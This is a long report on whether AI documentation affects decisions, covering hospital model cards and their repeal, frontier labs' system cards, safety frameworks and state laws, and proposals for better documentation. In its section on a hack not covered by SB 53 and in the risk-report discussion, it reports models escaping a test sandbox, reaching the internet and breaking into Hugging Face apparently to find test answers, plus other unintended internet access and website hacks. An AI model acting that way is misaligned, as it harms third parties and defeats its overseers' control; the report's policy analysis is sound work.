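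Some hospitals seem to have built the cards into their purchasing. A handbook on governing hospital AI, in its appendix on the rule, *ONC HTI-1*, makes the attributes a required item on the checklist for accepting a new clinical tool. It also says the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format. Adopting the format changes the paperwork, but the handbook gives no data on whether those centres then chose different tools.

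The handbook's reasons are partly defensive. It warns that a hospital takes on the risk if it uses a tool whose vendor cannot supply the attributes. It also treats all 31 attributes as required for prediction models that hospitals build themselves, which is doubtful because HTI-1 regulated developers of certified software. Surgeons read billing rules too broadly in much the same way, but here the extra work may have done some good, because a hospital that documents its own model has to find out how well the model performs.

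It is much less clear how often anyone opened the cards. According to Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), ONC concluded that clinicians in high-pressure work made little use of them. Gayed, whose newsletter recommends shares in the record vendor Oracle, goes further and calls the card "a screen nobody read". Critics of the repeal accept that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but neither side bases its argument on a published count. Such a count should have been easy to make, since the software containing the cards could log each time a user opened one.

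### The repeal

In December 2025, less than a year after the model card requirement took effect, ONC proposed to abolish it. The proposal, called HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC proposed dropping the cards because nobody had shown that they were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

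On 27 February 2026, the day the comment period closed, the California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC about the proposal and compared the cards to nutrition labels. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay against the repeal, calls HTI-1 the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, a large majority of those who commented on the cards wanted to keep them.

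ONC released that rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34 but still abolishes the source attributes and the risk-management duty, effective 28 December. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, discounted at 7% a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). This figure covers every change in the rule, and the cards were part of just one of the 21 criteria that ONC removed or revised.

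The saving gives a rough ceiling on what the cards cost. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so if the cards accounted for the whole $108.1 million, they cost about $18,000 a year per hospital. If they accounted for a tenth of it, they cost $1,800. A hospital might well recover that if a card helped it avoid one bad tool every few years, but nobody knows how often that happened, and if it never did, the cards weren't worth even $1,800.

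The work required of vendors may also affect hospitals' choice of software. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lighter certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. ONC's earlier slides, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026), estimated that the original proposal would save each developer an average of 4,000 hours in the first year, or roughly two people's full-time work. That much work is trivial for a company like Oracle but a serious burden for a start-up with ten staff. The estimate covers all the proposed cuts, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

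### Did ONC count the right readers?

Nonalgorithmic's main objection is that the card's main readers were always a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not the clinician on a night shift. Some public comments made the same point. The invented sepsis alert supports this, because a nurse can't do most of the things in the table's last column, such as testing the alert on local patients or switching it off for a whole ward. The card also stays the same from one patient to the next, so a nurse who has read it once has little reason to open it again.

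If the critics are right, people would rarely open the cards even if the cards worked perfectly. A committee might read a card once, before the hospital switches on a tool that hundreds of clinicians then use for years. A low count of openings at the bedside therefore wouldn't show whether committees had studied the cards.

The government itself had encouraged people to judge the cards by bedside use when it promised "clinical users", in its announcement of HTI-1, a consistent set of information about the algorithms behind their decisions. But Healthcare Dive reported at the time that access was for "a limited set of identified users", so some clinicians may have been unable to open a card. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes the cards as a way for health care providers to understand a tool before they use it, which fits the critics' account better.

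ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but still removed the model card requirement. Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with its decision on security. The proposal would also have abolished all 13 privacy and security criteria, but ONC kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that health care providers feared having to check for themselves that the software had these protections. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

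The same argument applies to the cards, because a rural hospital that cannot check its vendor's security features is even less able to find out which patients' data the vendor used to train a sepsis alert. Gayed defends the distinction by treating a vendor's explanation of its AI as a design choice that can be left to the market. A better defence is that a tester can confirm whether software encrypts data, while a source attribute is the vendor's own description and may be vague. But that is as much a reason to improve the cards as to abolish them.

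ONC's point about other regulators is only partly right. According to Nonalgorithmic, many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the rule against discrimination. A sepsis alert that misses half the cases in every group of patients might not break that rule.

Neither side brought much evidence. ONC relied on low use by one kind of reader and on a cost estimate that does not separate out the cards. Nonalgorithmic argues convincingly about who the readers should be, but does not name a hospital that rejected or switched off a tool because of a card. ONC was removing the requirement because nobody had shown that it worked, so it could reasonably have asked a sample of hospital committees about the cards before deciding.

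### How the cards do on the five tests

The cards' greatest weakness is timing. HTI-1 required vendors to provide them inside the record software, which a hospital normally opens after signing the contract. Many hospitals were also already using their tools before January 2025. A card could still inform the decision to switch a tool on or keep using it, and a buyer could ask to see it before signing, as the handbook's checklist recommends.

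Whether the model card reached someone who could stop the choice of software depended on the hospital. If a hospital had an AI committee, the committee was the natural reader. A small hospital without one may have had only busy clinicians to read the card, and in that case ONC's observation about the bedside is a fair criticism.

The cards had headings for known risks, unsuitable uses and performance, so they could include unfavorable information. But vendors wrote every entry themselves and had a commercial reason to play down problems. Tools did not have to reach a minimum level of performance, so a poor result did not disqualify them. The most candid vendors could also lose out to rivals, because a vaguer card met the same requirement.

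The remaining tests are whether a change followed and whether anyone recorded how they used the document. The academic centres' new forms are a start, but committee minutes would be stronger evidence, for example if they cited a sepsis alert's card in a decision to keep the alert switched off on surgical wards. Hospitals rarely publish such minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether the cards failed these tests.

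The mandate is also hard to judge because it lasted just under two years. During the second year, vendors and hospitals knew it might soon end, so they had little reason to build new routines around it. It took effect on the same date for all certified software, so researchers had no obvious group of similar hospitals without cards for comparison. The best available comparison may be between tools from record vendors, which needed cards, and tools from other companies, which did not. Researchers could check whether hospitals became quicker to restrict or drop the record vendors' tools after January 2025. But the two kinds of tool may differ in quality and price, and a tool that comes with the record system is usually harder to replace.

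### Keeping the attributes without the rule

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. This would solve the timing problem, because the buyer would see the card before paying. It would also give the hospital a record of the vendor's promises to use in a dispute.

Asking for the model card again at every update matters because a card describes one version of a tool. Suppose a vendor retrains its sepsis alert and the share of cases it catches falls from 80% to 70%. If the new card replaces the old one, the hospital may not notice the drop. A contract could require the vendor to supply the card's entries as a data file with a version number and to keep earlier files. The hospital's software could then compare versions and show the safety team which entries had changed. A machine-readable file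 would also make missing or outdated entries easy to spot, though it would not ensure that the entries were true or specific.

Large academic centres can probably get such terms, but small hospitals may not be able to, for the reason they gave when they asked ONC to keep the security criteria. They might have a better chance if they bought as a group or used a standard contract.

With the federal risk-management duty gone, hospitals will also have to do more of the monitoring. Nonalgorithmic suggests that they record how often staff override an alert or reverse a tool's output. It points to Medicare's six-state trial of AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments before paying for them. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, while 84% were approved after human review. Reviewers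 therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of these may not be mistakes, because the AI may have been supposed to pass them on to a person. A vendor could not have put this figure on a model card before the tool went into use, because it comes from real requests.

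## Do system cards and risk reports affect the release of the most advanced models?

Hospitals usually saw a vendor's model card after signing the contract. The companies that build the most advanced AI models can use their own documents much earlier, because the same company runs the tests, writes up the results and decides whether to release the model. Most have also published rules on which results should change that decision.

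### From test result to release

Companies call these rules safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The steps are broadly similar:

1. Capability tests. The company measures how much harm the model could help someone do. It often tests a version without safeguards, since a refusal would hide what the model can do.
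2. A threshold. The framework describes a level of ability that calls for more protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
3. Safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds protections such as misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.
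4. A release decision. At Anthropic, specialists pass their findings to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how they change the company's overall assessment of risk.
5. A system card, which the company publishes with the model.

Outsiders can read the framework and the system card in full, but they see only the test results the company selects. Few companies publish evidence that their safeguards work. Outsiders also see the outcome of the release decision and the company's explanation for it, but not what anyone argued beforehand or who disagreed.

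Companies also do not normally publish system cards for models they hold back. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) was the company's first for a model it did not make generally available. The public record therefore mostly covers models that were approved for release, and readers cannot tell from it how many were not.

A few outsiders, including government institutes and evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, see more, but mostly by invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In November Anthropic announced that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access". These evaluators may be able to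 observe release decisions, but their value to the public will depend on what they are free to publish.

### The laws behind the documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law aimed specifically at advanced AI, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025). Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

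The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government then checks their claims. A test result obliges a company to hold a model back only if the company's own framework requires it, and the company can rewrite that framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

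New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Legislators had already removed a requirement to hire outside auditors (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

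In Europe, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code and xAI signed only this chapter, while Meta refused to sign any of it. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to go ahead. Most system cards leave out these details, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

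| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who gets the documents | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | The public; a state office for incidents and for risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Starts January 2027 | The public; the state's financial regulator for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The AI Office; the public gets summaries | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

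The American laws may not last in this form. KPMG (2026) noted in August that it was unclear whether federal policy would override them.

### A hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated system, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack several days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

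SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. According to KQED, companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling the omission a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

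California is investigating the incident anyway. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, a month after the office opened a formal investigation. Investigators can obtain test logs and internal messages that no system card contains. It is doubtful that the investigation could end in a penalty under SB 53, because OpenAI had no duty to report.

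The unreleased model had taken part in an attack on another company before anyone outside its developer could have read a system card about it. Safety frameworks developed around release, which is too late to prevent harm done during testing or internal use.

### Two precautions in 2025

The best early evidence that a framework influenced a release comes from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025. In a small trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed its framework's threshold for stricter safeguards. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. They included new classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model.

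OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated the model's ability "High" as a precaution and added safeguards.

In both cases, the company had published the rule in advance and made a burdensome change after an unwelcome result. The findings changed the conditions of release but apparently not the date. The companies could do this because they had spent months preparing. OpenAI, for example, had announced in June that it expected its next models to reach the "High" level. The framework probably had its main effect earlier, by giving engineers a reason to finish the classifiers before a model needed them.

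### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Before letting staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had done so. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to release it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

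Here a documented finding clearly preceded a major decision, and the card gives the reason. But Anthropic writes in the card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's core threats did not include cyberattacks. For the core threats, such as biological weapons, Anthropic judged the risk low enough for its rules to allow a general release.

So the test, not the published threshold, changed the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, thinks this is now typical. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report, he writes that he takes such documents seriously but not literally. He expects a company to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it falls below the threshold, and to find a way around the threshold for a model that seems harmless. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have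 made good release decisions so far, but would prefer them to keep their promises even when one looks silly.

The developer may also have limited the release to partners to gain publicity and save computing power, though a general release would have brought in more sales.

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 (Reuters, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Within weeks it withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export-control order (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). A jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards, had prompted the order. The models returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). The system card had not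 led Anthropic to hold the model back, but an outside demonstration of the jailbreak and the government's order led it to withdraw the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a power that same month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as arguing that existing transparency laws are not enough and that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

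### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company disclosed three decisions that are easy to confuse. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, limited its own staff's use of one model, and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Only the pause on general release clearly followed a finding about a safeguard. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That passage gives no test score or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short or what result would end the pause. An internal document most likely informed the decision, but the public has only Amodei's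 statement as evidence of the finding.

The company limited internal use while it continued its tests and strengthened its monitoring. By contrast, Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay may have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not see the delays as a disaster.

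### Late cards, missing cards and ignored warnings

Several companies released major models in 2025 before publishing a card, and OpenAI released one without ever writing a card for it.

| Model | Release | System or model card | The company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | Published it when more subscribers got access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | The first release was experimental |
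| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

A card published three weeks late can't have informed anyone who started using the model on the first day, though the company may still have run its tests in time. Google's explanation is the weakest, because people could use an "experimental" model for the same purposes as a finished one. OpenAI's is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no new abilities, but it left the company to decide which models need a card. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish their reports on new frontier models on time.

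The gap in 2026 concerns models that companies use only internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a periodic risk report and intends it for internal use only. It therefore has no system card, though Anthropic's staff use it to develop other models. Under SB 53, companies send the state their assessments of risks from internal use, but the public does not see them.

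That document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also contains warnings that had little visible effect on releases. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company admitted that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. At least one published rating had therefore been too favourable, although Anthropic presumably believed it at the time.

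The report also described failures in the company's own hacking tests. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 times when a model had unintended access to the internet, and three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found these only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old records.

Anthropic took account of these events in its next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It released the models anyway, though they were better at hacking than any it had released before. This is defensible if "low" is an acceptable risk, and the company may have fixed its test environments without saying so in the card. But Anthropic had learned that its monitoring missed real attacks, and the only change it made public was the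 higher rating.

### Rewriting the rules as a model approaches them

A threshold binds a company less if the company can change it. Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered sophisticated attackers inside the company. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, three months before it rated ChatGPT agent "High". It added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections, but promised to announce any such change and stay more protective than the competitor.

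Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its policy's unilateral commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors went ahead. The company began using Mythos Preview internally in the same month, so it was close to finishing its most capable model when it loosened the rules. This does not prove that the model caused the change, since revising a policy takes a long time.

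The change was part of a trend. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

Anthropic reworded two thresholds in its August risk report, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the research wording harder to follow but acceptable, and worries that the weapons wording covers only one route to a weapon. In the August report, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

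The companies have a fair argument for revising their frameworks. They wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure these abilities, and a company that can never relax a rule has a reason to make it weak from the start. Anthropic's new policy also added duties, such as regular reports on the combined risk from all its models. But the timing creates suspicion. A company that revised its threshold a year before any model came near it would be more convincing than one that did so during the final tests. Nine months after Kaplan's remark, Anthropic did delay a training run on its own, even though it had dropped the promise.

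### More careful, or more vague?

SB 53 punishes a company for false statements and for breaking its own framework. A lawyer might respond by checking every number, or by removing the numbers and the definite promises. Two of Anthropic's system cards, one from before and one from after the law took effect, show signs of both.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
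| Length | About 120 pages | More than 200 pages |
| Use of thresholds | Do the tests rule out each safety level? | How high is the overall risk, in light of all the evidence? |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule out the third safety level; ruled out the fourth | Known weapons: "very low but not negligible"; novel ones: "low (with substantial uncertainty)" |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model" |

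The later card is more open about the limits of the company's knowledge. In it, Anthropic admits that it found mistakes late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it is not confident it has found them all. The ban on false statements has not stopped Anthropic from making these admissions, even though they could embarrass it in court.

The later card is also harder to prove wrong. An outsider with access to the model could repeat a test and show that the model fails a fixed limit, but no experiment can show that a risk is "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic itself mixed up these labels in the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary rated the risk of misalignment "low" and the detailed section rated it "very low", until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary about two weeks after releasing the models.

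Legal caution may explain the change, but so may the limits of Anthropic's testing. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the company's most concrete tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic had to rely on trends and on its staff's impressions, which it describes as "inherently subjective". It would have faced this problem even without SB 53.

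Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy somewhat separate from its legal obligations. A footnote in the Mythos Preview card refers readers to a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for the legal definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A company with one framework for regulators and another for the public can make the voluntary one more ambitious, since regulators will mainly hold the company to the other.

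Vague wording is useful to a company because it makes a breach harder to establish, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyberattacks but had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

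Following these laws does not protect a company from lawsuits over harm, and Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Outside auditors could make vague wording less useful to companies by asking what a company means by "low" and which result would have changed the rating. Illinois will require audits, though auditors whom the companies choose and pay may not question them very hard. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can already order an external review of the company's risk reports, but it did not order one for the August report.

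## Which documentation designs stay useful for decisions?

When a company rates a risk as "low", readers learn little unless they also know which result would have changed the rating. A developer can put that information in the document from the start. Producing it takes much more testing than writing, as one warning about the hiring software shows.

### One warning, rewritten

Suppose the seller of the hiring software tells employers, "The model may be less accurate for some groups." An employer can't tell from this which groups might be affected, how much less accurate the model might be for them, or what to do about it.

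The test behind the table on page 212 could support a better entry. Two recruiters read old applications and picked out the qualified applicants. The firm then calculated what share of them the software had ranked too low to get an interview. Before running the test, the firm had decided not to sell the software for automatic rejection if this share exceeded 15% in any age group.

| Part of the entry | Rewritten text | Decision it serves |
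|---|---|---|
| Group | Applicants over fifty-five, compared with everyone else | An employer decides whether the warning matters. For a scheme open only to recent graduates in their twenties, it doesn't. |
| Sample | 400 qualified applicants over fifty-five and 1,500 others; version 3.1, tested in May | An engineer decides whether to trust the difference or collect more data. |
| Error rate | The software ranked 26% of the older group too low for an interview, against 12% of the others | A manager decides whether to release, retrain or restrict the software. |
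| Use ruled out | Rejecting anyone whose application no person has read | An employer decides whether to buy the software and how to set it up. |
| Recheck | Retest after any retraining, or if the older group's error rate passes 30% in a quarterly sample of 200 | The employer and the developer decide when to stop relying on the May result. |

With a sample of 400, the older group's true error rate probably lies between 22% and 30%, so it is almost certainly above 12%. If the firm had tested only 40 older applicants and found ten errors, the range would be about 14% to 40%, and a manager might sensibly ask for more data before deciding.

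The 30% recheck threshold balances unnecessary retests against missed increases. If the true rate stays at 26%, a quarterly sample of 200 will exceed 30% by chance about 9% of the time, so the firm will run an unnecessary retest roughly once every three years. If the rate rises to 36%, a single sample will exceed the threshold about 95% of the time.

Writing the entry takes a few minutes, but if the two recruiters each spend ten minutes on every application, reviewing the 1,900 in the sample takes more than 630 hours in total. They also had to read the applications from unqualified applicants.

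The seller has reasons to prefer the vague sentence. The new entry would help the lawyer of a rejected fifty-eight-year-old applicant, and a rival's vaguer warning may sound safer to a buyer. Even with the new entry, a recruiter could read a low-ranked application and still follow the ranking.

### Gates and people who can refuse

The firm's 15% limit determines whether the product can be released. A manager who has named the result that would stop a sale finds it harder to explain that result away a week before the launch. The best evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which added burdensome safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had reached capability levels set in their frameworks.

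A firm can also move its limit, as Anthropic did when it narrowed a security standard eight days before a launch. Such changes would at least be visible if the firm dated every limit, kept the old versions in the file and had someone outside the product team approve changes. A limit so loose that everything passes is harder to detect, because only someone who knows the field can tell whether 15% is strict.

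Limits also miss dangers nobody foresaw. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which the core threats in the company's policy did not cover. A gate should therefore let someone stop a release that passes every test.

The document needs one named reader who is responsible for it and can refuse the release, so that nobody can assume a colleague has read it. Several people signed the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft without reading it properly. American employers got better results from diversity training and evaluations when they put a person or committee in charge.

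The weakness of this design is that readers can give in to pressure from the business, as JPMorgan's model reviewers did. A reader who refuses to approve a launch needs the backing of someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it, and a firm with five staff may have nobody like that.

People can sign a file without reading it, so a firm could ask the named reader at the release meeting to describe the file's worst result without notes. Direct questions worked well in Boyd's experiment with the shop cameras.

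### Short documents for separate readers

Most of an Annex IV file is of no use to an employer, but engineers need details that no employer would read. A developer can keep one full record and take short extracts from it for other readers. The manager would get the results that missed a limit, and the employer would get the error rates and the uses those rates rule out.

Vendors wrote the hospital model cards for everybody, and the dispute over them shows the risk of not deciding who the reader is. The surgical checklist, which a team goes through aloud in one room, is a better design to follow.

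But every extract is another chance to leave out unfavorable results, such as the results for specific groups that the AI Act lets a seller omit from the instructions for use. A firm could guard against this by requiring each extract to include every result that missed a limit.

### Entries taken from test logs

When people update several documents about one system by hand, the documents soon become inconsistent. The program that runs the tests can instead write the figures into each document, with the date, version and sample size. If engineers release version 3.2 without repeating the age test, the 26% figure from that test is still labelled "version 3.1", so readers can see that it is old.

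Toma and colleagues found a speech recognition model whose research paper gave 80 for a setting that its configuration file gave as 128. People often miss such differences, as participants in the DocML trial did. A figure taken directly from the software can't differ from it in this way.

Developers seem willing to accept AI-generated documentation. *CIAO* (2026) describes a process in which a language model documents a program's structure from its code, in a few minutes and at little cost. Developers found the results broadly accurate but weaker on the wider context and on how the software is deployed.

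Gebru and colleagues worried that automating datasheets would remove the reflection they were meant to prompt. A log holds figures only for tests that someone ran, and some qualities are hard to test. *VERA* (2026), a paper on a dashboard for checking language models against the AI Act, notes that explainability has no agreed technical definition. It therefore makes sense to take the figures from the log and have a person write what those figures rule out.

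### Challenge and spot checks

A challenger from outside the product team can pick claims from the documentation at random and repeat the tests behind them. If five of 50 claims are wrong, a challenger who checks ten has about a 69% chance of finding at least one error, and one who checks 20 has about a 93% chance. The team doesn't know which claims the challenger will pick, so it has a reason to check all 50.

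American bank regulators have asked for this general kind of challenge since 2011, but they have not published figures on whether it prevents losses. Outsiders can also challenge a company when it publishes claims they can check, as Cloudflare did with Perplexity's description of its web crawlers.

Spot checks only test what the file contains. If the firm never tested the system on older applicants, checking the fifty figures won't reveal that gap. A challenger therefore also needs time to ask questions that the file doesn't answer, and a challenger paid by the firm may be reluctant to ask them.

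### Protection and legal credit

To counter lawyers' advice against written reports, Schwarcz and colleagues propose publishing the findings and keeping the discussion confidential. In the hiring example, the 26% figure would be public, but an engineer's memo blaming training data from employers who had mostly hired people in their thirties would stay confidential.

A firm might then file its inconvenient results as "discussion". Requiring firms to publish every measured result would prevent this, but it would also give them a reason to measure less.

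Legal credit could counter that temptation if courts or regulators treated firms more leniently for running suitable tests and acting on the results, whatever forms they had filled in. In the invented release example, the firm acted on its test result once ignoring a flag meant losing its legal protection. The Texas defence does not include that condition.

Someone would still have to decide which tests were suitable. If the state publishes a list, firms may run only those tests. If judges decide case by case, firms won't know in advance whether testing will help them. Lower fines are probably a safer reward than immunity from lawsuits, because the rejected applicant could still claim compensation.

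### Recording what a document changed

Software can log who opened a document, although a person can open a file without reading it. A release record can show which finding led to which change. Records like these would have improved the argument over hospital model cards.

Counting decisions would be more informative. A firm might report that it released forty models in a year and delayed or changed six of them because of a documented finding.

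Company lawyers will dislike such a log, since it could prove that a manager opened the age table and released the software the same afternoon. They may advise managers not to open the file. A firm can prevent this by blocking release until the named reader has reviewed the file. Staff could still invent trivial changes to have something to record.

### Language models that write the documents

Language models can now draft most of a model card, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for not having one. Several 2026 studies measured how well they do this, mostly using models released in 2025. Current models probably make fewer mistakes.

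Language models found at least one error in nearly half of the 48 cards that Toma and colleagues generated with other models, but the researchers did not confirm the errors by hand. About 60% of the errors contradicted the card's cited source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. About 23% were guesses that no source supported.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models write cards for 2,541 AI models and datasets, based on the research papers behind them. The best model left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards for models and 30% of those for datasets. On average, the ten covered fewer than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance, topics on which papers contain little information.

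Fuller cards did not always score higher for quality. GPT-5 mini covered 22% of the fields for models and scored 4.28 out of 5, while Google's Gemma 3 covered 73% and scored 3.94. Language models also did this scoring and wrote the reference cards, though people checked a sample. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for human review.

Toma and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to move the text of an existing card into a standard template. They instructed the model to add nothing, but it invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 subsections, most often those on intended users and ethics. In 10 cards it copied the template's own instructions into the ethics section. In one card it added broad claims about safety practices. An auditor who counted filled fields would have recorded some of these additions as improvements.

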